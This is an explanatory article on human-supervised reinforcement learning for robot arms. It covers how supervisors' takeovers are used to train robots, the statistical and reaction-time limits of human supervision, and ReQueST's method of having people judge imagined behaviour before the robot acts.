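time = seconds per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

In Pong, someone had to watch for 0.8 × 166 × 120 seconds, or about 4.4 hours, to collect 120 examples of attempted catastrophes. The safer a robot already is, the longer someone has to watch it to collect examples of danger. Once the software had learned to avoid catastrophes, it attempted one only about every 100,000 observations, so collecting the same 120 examples would have taken about 110 days.

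Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, trained real robot arms with the HIL-SERL system. A human supervisor can take over at any step with a SpaceMouse, a knob that steers the arm in three dimensions. The software stores every step in one data set and copies the takeover steps into a second, which starts with 20 to 30 demonstrations. Each training update draws equally from both sets, which gives takeovers extra weight. The reward also comes from people, through a classifier trained on about 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure.

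The arms reached 100% success on tasks such as inserting computer memory and passing an object from one arm to the other, mostly after 1 to 2.5 hours of training. For tasks involving contact, Luo and colleagues did not rely on takeovers alone. They also protected the robot with a low-level impedance controller that had limits on its targets, so it could explore with random actions. For one very fast task, whipping a block out of a Jenga tower, stepping in was impractical, so they used 30 recorded demonstrations instead of live corrections.

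### What a supervisor can guarantee

Suppose a learning run contains 200 dangerous moments and the supervisor has an independent 2% chance of missing each one. The chance of catching all 200 is 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 1.8%. Not every miss injures someone, but if each one did, a 99% chance of a run without injury would require a miss rate of at most about 1 in 20,000. Verifying that rate with 95% confidence would take about 60,000 dangerous moments in a row without a miss, so nobody could establish it for a particular supervisor.

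Reaction time also limits supervision, which protects people much better from slow movements than from fast ones. If the supervisor takes half a second to react, an arm moving at 0.6 metres per second travels 30 centimetres before the supervisor intervenes. It then needs another 16 centimetres to stop, given the delay and braking limit used earlier for an industrial arm. At 0.1 metres per second, the total distance is about 7 centimetres.

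The handovers that people liked in Kupcsik and colleagues' study lasted only 0.4 to 0.6 seconds, so the cup would often reach the hand before a supervisor could respond. A limit on contact force therefore needs an automatic safeguard, such as a safety filter. Saunders and colleagues tested only catastrophes that the supervisor could avert at the last moment, and they rule out inherently fast tasks.

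A badly learned reward can give the supervisor more dangerous moments to catch, although it doesn't mislead them directly, because they watch the robot's movements. If a few misread answers make the arm move faster and dangerous moments double from 200 to 400, the chance that the supervisor catches them all falls from 1.8% to about 0.03%.

### What the robot learns from a takeover

HIL-SERL mainly learns from the actions people take while controlling the robot. Several systems from 2026 also learn from a person's decision to step in.

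Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?*, use takeovers to predict future ones. Their system, WHIRL, trains an arm with a 16-joint robotic hand. The operator takes control with a foot pedal, which also labels every step as human or autonomous. From these labels, a learned model predicts the chance that the operator will be in control at the next step. The software then favours actions with a high value of

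predicted reward − a·(chance that the attempt ends) − b·(chance of a takeover) − c·(model uncertainty)

where a, b and c are weights. Operators usually act before a failure, so the takeover term gives an earlier warning than the failure itself would. Yin and colleagues kept this prediction out of the reward, because otherwise one operator's habits would distort the robot's long-term estimate of what is worth doing.

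With the pedal disabled, the trained hand grasped a LEGO piece in 29 of 30 attempts, compared with 23 of 30 for a similar method without the model. On a drawer-opening task, WHIRL reduced the share of steps under human control at the end of training from 11.3% to 1.8%. Each result comes from one operator and one training run. The operator followed a strict rule of taking over only when the hand was about to drop the object or leave its workspace, which made each takeover an unusually clear sign of trouble. Ordinary users would probably be less consistent.

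*GAINS* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured that inconsistency. Two operators each watched 100 videos of robot failures five times and marked when they would step in. More than half of the timings differed by over a third of a second. For one operator, 13% differed by more than 3.3 seconds, long enough for an arm moving at 0.6 metres per second to travel about 2 metres. People might react more consistently to a real emergency than to a video, but they will still take over on some occasions and not on others when the robot makes the same movement.

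GAINS learns a range of possible outcomes for each action instead of a single average. The robot considers several actions and picks the one whose worst outcomes are least bad. Suppose one action scores 10 four times out of five and −1 otherwise, for an average of 7.8, while another always scores 7. A robot that compared averages would choose the first, but one that compared only the worst fifth of outcomes would choose the second. GAINS achieved a 22% higher success rate than RLIF, an earlier method that also penalizes actions leading to takeovers but learns only each action's average value.

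In *OHP-RL* (Mo, Li and colleagues, 2026), a takeover counts as a preference: at that moment, the person preferred their own action to the one the robot proposed. Training moves the policy towards the person's action and away from the rejected one. A learned weight sets the strength of this push, and its target is

1 / (1 + e^(−[Q(person's action) − Q(robot's action)]))

where Q is the estimated future reward. If Q is 0.9 for the person's action and 0.3 for the robot's, the weight is 0.65. If the robot improves until those values are reversed, the weight falls to 0.35. The robot can therefore outgrow clumsy corrections. On three tasks with a real arm, the method achieved high success rates with less human effort than earlier methods.

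This weighting has a safety drawback because Q measures only success at the task. In one task, the robot has to press a bell from above, since pushing from the side could tip it over. If a sideways movement rings the bell sooner, Q may be higher for that movement than for the person's correction. The correction then gets less weight, even though the person made it for safety.

### Dangerous or merely unproductive?

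People often take over from a robot that isn't endangering anything. Luo and colleagues recommend stepping in when the robot is stuck or heading for a state it can't recover from. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) lists the situations in which HIL-SERL needed help. The arm hovered around one spot, moved steadily away from its target, jammed near the target or risked hitting an obstacle, and only the last of these clearly involves danger.

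A robot can learn to break a safety rule rather than be slow if the software treats all takeovers alike. GAINS gives a penalty of −1 for a safety violation and for the step before any takeover. In its simulations, a violation also ends the attempt. Ignoring discounting, an attempt that ends in a violation scores −1, while one with two takeovers for slowness and no success scores −2.

Reports of reduced human effort should be read with the same confusion in mind. *UniIntervene* (Deng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) automates the response to stalled progress. It estimates how close the robot is to finishing and adds up the recent shortfall against an expected rate of progress. When the shortfall is large, it looks up a similar situation from past takeovers and steers the arm towards a state that led to progress then. On five tasks, this reduced the share of steps under human control from 34.3% to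 14.6% and raised the average success rate from 81% to 88%.

Deng and colleagues designed the system for attempts that are unproductive but not unsafe, so a 57% reduction in human control doesn't imply an equal reduction in danger. If 10 of every 100 takeovers prevent harm and the other 90 deal with stalls, the system could eliminate 57 of those 90 and still leave all 10 dangerous cases to the supervisor.

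A successor, *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026), learns during training when to let the robot act alone, when to steer it towards a demonstrated path and when to run a scripted routine. It also withholds help at intervals to test what the robot can do by itself. Lin and colleagues compared it with three earlier systems on five tasks.

| System | Steps under human control | Success rate |
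|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | 54.0% | 83.7% |
| AutoSERL | 14.3% | 73.7% |
| UniIntervene | 18.8% | 83.7% |
| UniIntervene++ | 0.8% | 89.7% |

Lin and colleagues keep human takeover as a separate safety override. The supervisor still has to watch for danger but has almost nothing else to do, which could make it harder to stay alert. The share of steps that need human control also varies between studies. On whiteboard wiping with the same model of arm, HIL-SERL needed it for 30.5% of steps in Deng and colleagues' tests and 63.1% in the later tests.

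AutoSERL, the system by Liu, Yu and colleagues, replaces the supervisor with rules based on one demonstration. When the arm strays more than 2 centimetres from the demonstrated path, the software usually guides it back, which also keeps it away from obstacles. In tests with fixed starting positions, the software switched off all this guidance after the first successful attempt with fewer than 10 interventions. The robot is then free to improve on the demonstration, but it loses its protection against collisions.

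Researchers often develop these methods with simulated supervisors, because experiments with people are slow. Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, found that common models of intervention don't match what people do. In one such model, people step in when the robot's current action is much worse than the best one available. Eight people supervised a simulated arm over 24 training runs, totalling about 200,000 steps. The robot's current action was about equally good whether or not people stepped in. People tended to take over after progress had stalled or reversed over several steps.

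Their corrections were often poor too. In 30.1% of takeovers, the robot ended up further from its goal than when the person stepped in. On average, corrective actions implied about three times as many steps to the goal as the best action, while demonstrations recorded in advance implied about twice as many. Software that copies every correction as if it came from an expert will therefore copy many mistakes.

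A new model that predicts human interventions from recent progress identified 61% of the steps under human control in fresh data, compared with 45% for the model based on single actions. It also ranked six learning algorithms in the same order as tests with real people. But fewer than one in five of the interventions it predicted happened, so it is more useful for comparing algorithms than for predicting when a particular person will step in.

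Teegavarapu and colleagues' learning method, Q-OIL, gives a bonus to the actions people take during a takeover, but treats them as suggestions to explore. It keeps this bonus out of its estimate of future reward, because otherwise the mistakes that prompted the takeover would also look valuable for leading to a bonus. On a real robot arm, its success rates were 10% to 50% higher than those of earlier methods, with almost 30% less human effort.

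The study doesn't show how people react to danger, because participants stepped in when they thought the robot was failing or making too little progress, and in the real-robot tests the software confined the arm to a safe box. People might react immediately to a sudden lunge, however much progress the robot had made. Still, a robot can't assume that a takeover means danger or that a trial without one was safe. The simplest remedy would be to ask people for their reason after each takeover, as Kazantzidis and colleagues did for driving clips. Takeovers prompted by danger should then tighten the safety constraint, and the rest should change the reward.

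### Judging behaviour that never happens

A robot still has to come close to danger before a person takes over. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, avoid this by asking people about behaviour the robot has never tried. Their method, ReQueST, starts with a learned model of how actions change the robot's surroundings. Leike and Reddy (2019), in *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours*, describe two phases. In the first, the software uses this model to generate imaginary behaviour, and a person labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe. Once the person is satisfied with the learned reward, the robot starts to act, using the same model to plan ahead.

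The software generates four types of behaviour for people to judge:

- **Uncertain behaviour.** Several versions of the reward model disagree about it, so a label is likely to change their predictions.
- **Behaviour with high predicted reward.** If the software has wrongly concluded that the seated person loves fast handovers, it will show them a cup slamming into a hand, and they can correct the mistake before it happens.
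- **Behaviour with low predicted reward.** This provides examples of danger, which ordinary data often lacks.
- **Novel behaviour.** It differs from everything the person has already labelled.

In earlier sections, the most informative comparison could require a dangerous trial. Here it requires only an animation. But an animation can be so strange that nobody can judge it, so ReQueST chooses behaviour that maximizes

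usefulness of the label + λ × log(probability of the behaviour under the model)

A larger λ makes the behaviour more realistic. In a simple navigation task, ReQueST worked best with λ at zero, because it could then show places that the robot could not easily reach from its starting point. In a car-racing game, it worked best when it showed only behaviour that was possible under the model.

The navigation task had a goal in one corner and a trap near the opposite one. The robot started on the goal's side during training and beside the trap in the final test. ReQueST, using labels from simulated users, learned to recognise every unsafe state without visiting any, and its final agent never entered the trap. Methods that used labels of real behaviour never learned that the trap existed, and their agents failed 75% of the time. Reddy and colleagues chose the starting positions to expose this weakness,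 so the gap would probably be smaller in a less extreme test.

ReQueST also turns the labels into a single reward, with no separate safety constraint. Suppose a good step is worth 1, a neutral step 0 and an unsafe step −10. If the model assigns a fast movement a 60% chance of being good and a 5% chance of being unsafe, its reward is 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1. The robot would choose it over a movement that is certainly neutral, despite the 5% chance of harm.

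### A test with real people in 3D

In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) tested ReQueST with real people in a simulated arena, where an agent had to collect apples without falling off the edge. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours in total exploring the arena while trying to avoid the edge, and the software learned its model from the recordings. Contractors then spent another 10 hours watching generated clips and drawing a reward curve for each.

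During training, ReQueST caused 3 to 20 times fewer falls than standard reinforcement learning, whose agent fell more than 900 times even in the best case before it learned to avoid the edge. All of ReQueST's training falls were mistakes by the contractors, and Rahtz and colleagues acknowledge making little effort to prevent them. Removing the recordings with falls did not significantly change the final agent's safety, so in this arena the model did not need examples of failure. The ReQueST agent collected two of the three apples on average, while the standard agent collected all three.

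With only the labels "good", "unsafe" and "neutral" instead of detailed reward curves, the agent barely managed to collect one apple, because only about 10 of the first 500 generated clips showed an apple being collected. A team training a robot would therefore need both a large set of safe recordings and feedback more detailed than these labels.

### When the simulator is wrong

The learned model is least reliable where the robot has the least data, and careful exploration collects little data about dangerous behaviour. After trials at 0.2 and 0.3 metres per second, the Gaussian process in the first section estimated a contact force of 19 newtons at 0.8 metres per second, give or take 8. A simulator built from those trials might show the seated person a contact of 19 newtons, just within the limit, when the real force would be 26. The person could then answer every question honestly and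 still approve a handover that exceeds the limit.

Asking people more questions would not expose this error, because every animation comes from the same model. ReQueST's uncertain queries would not expose it either, because they are chosen for disagreement about the reward, and the mistake is about the force. Planning also tends to exploit the model's errors, just as maximizing reward exploited the Blocker's.

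Collecting better data itself requires safe exploration. Reddy and colleagues collected data with random actions, which they acknowledge can lead to unsafe states. They argue that the same model can be reused for many later tasks, which spreads the burden of data collection across them. Reward-free exploration could collect the data while keeping average harm within a set limit, but it needs a safe baseline policy. Rahtz and colleagues relied on people to explore, which is safe only if those people can steer the robot close to danger without causing harm.

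Some dangers also give no warning. Rahtz and colleagues describe a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor. The cup is safe until the robot opens its fingers, and recordings of safe behaviour contain no near misses from which a model could learn what happens when it does. Rahtz and colleagues leave tests on real robots to future work.

The seated person may also approve a fast handover on a screen but flinch when the real arm moves towards them. Even after they have spent a long session judging animations, the first real handovers would need a low speed, an automatic force limit and someone ready to take over.
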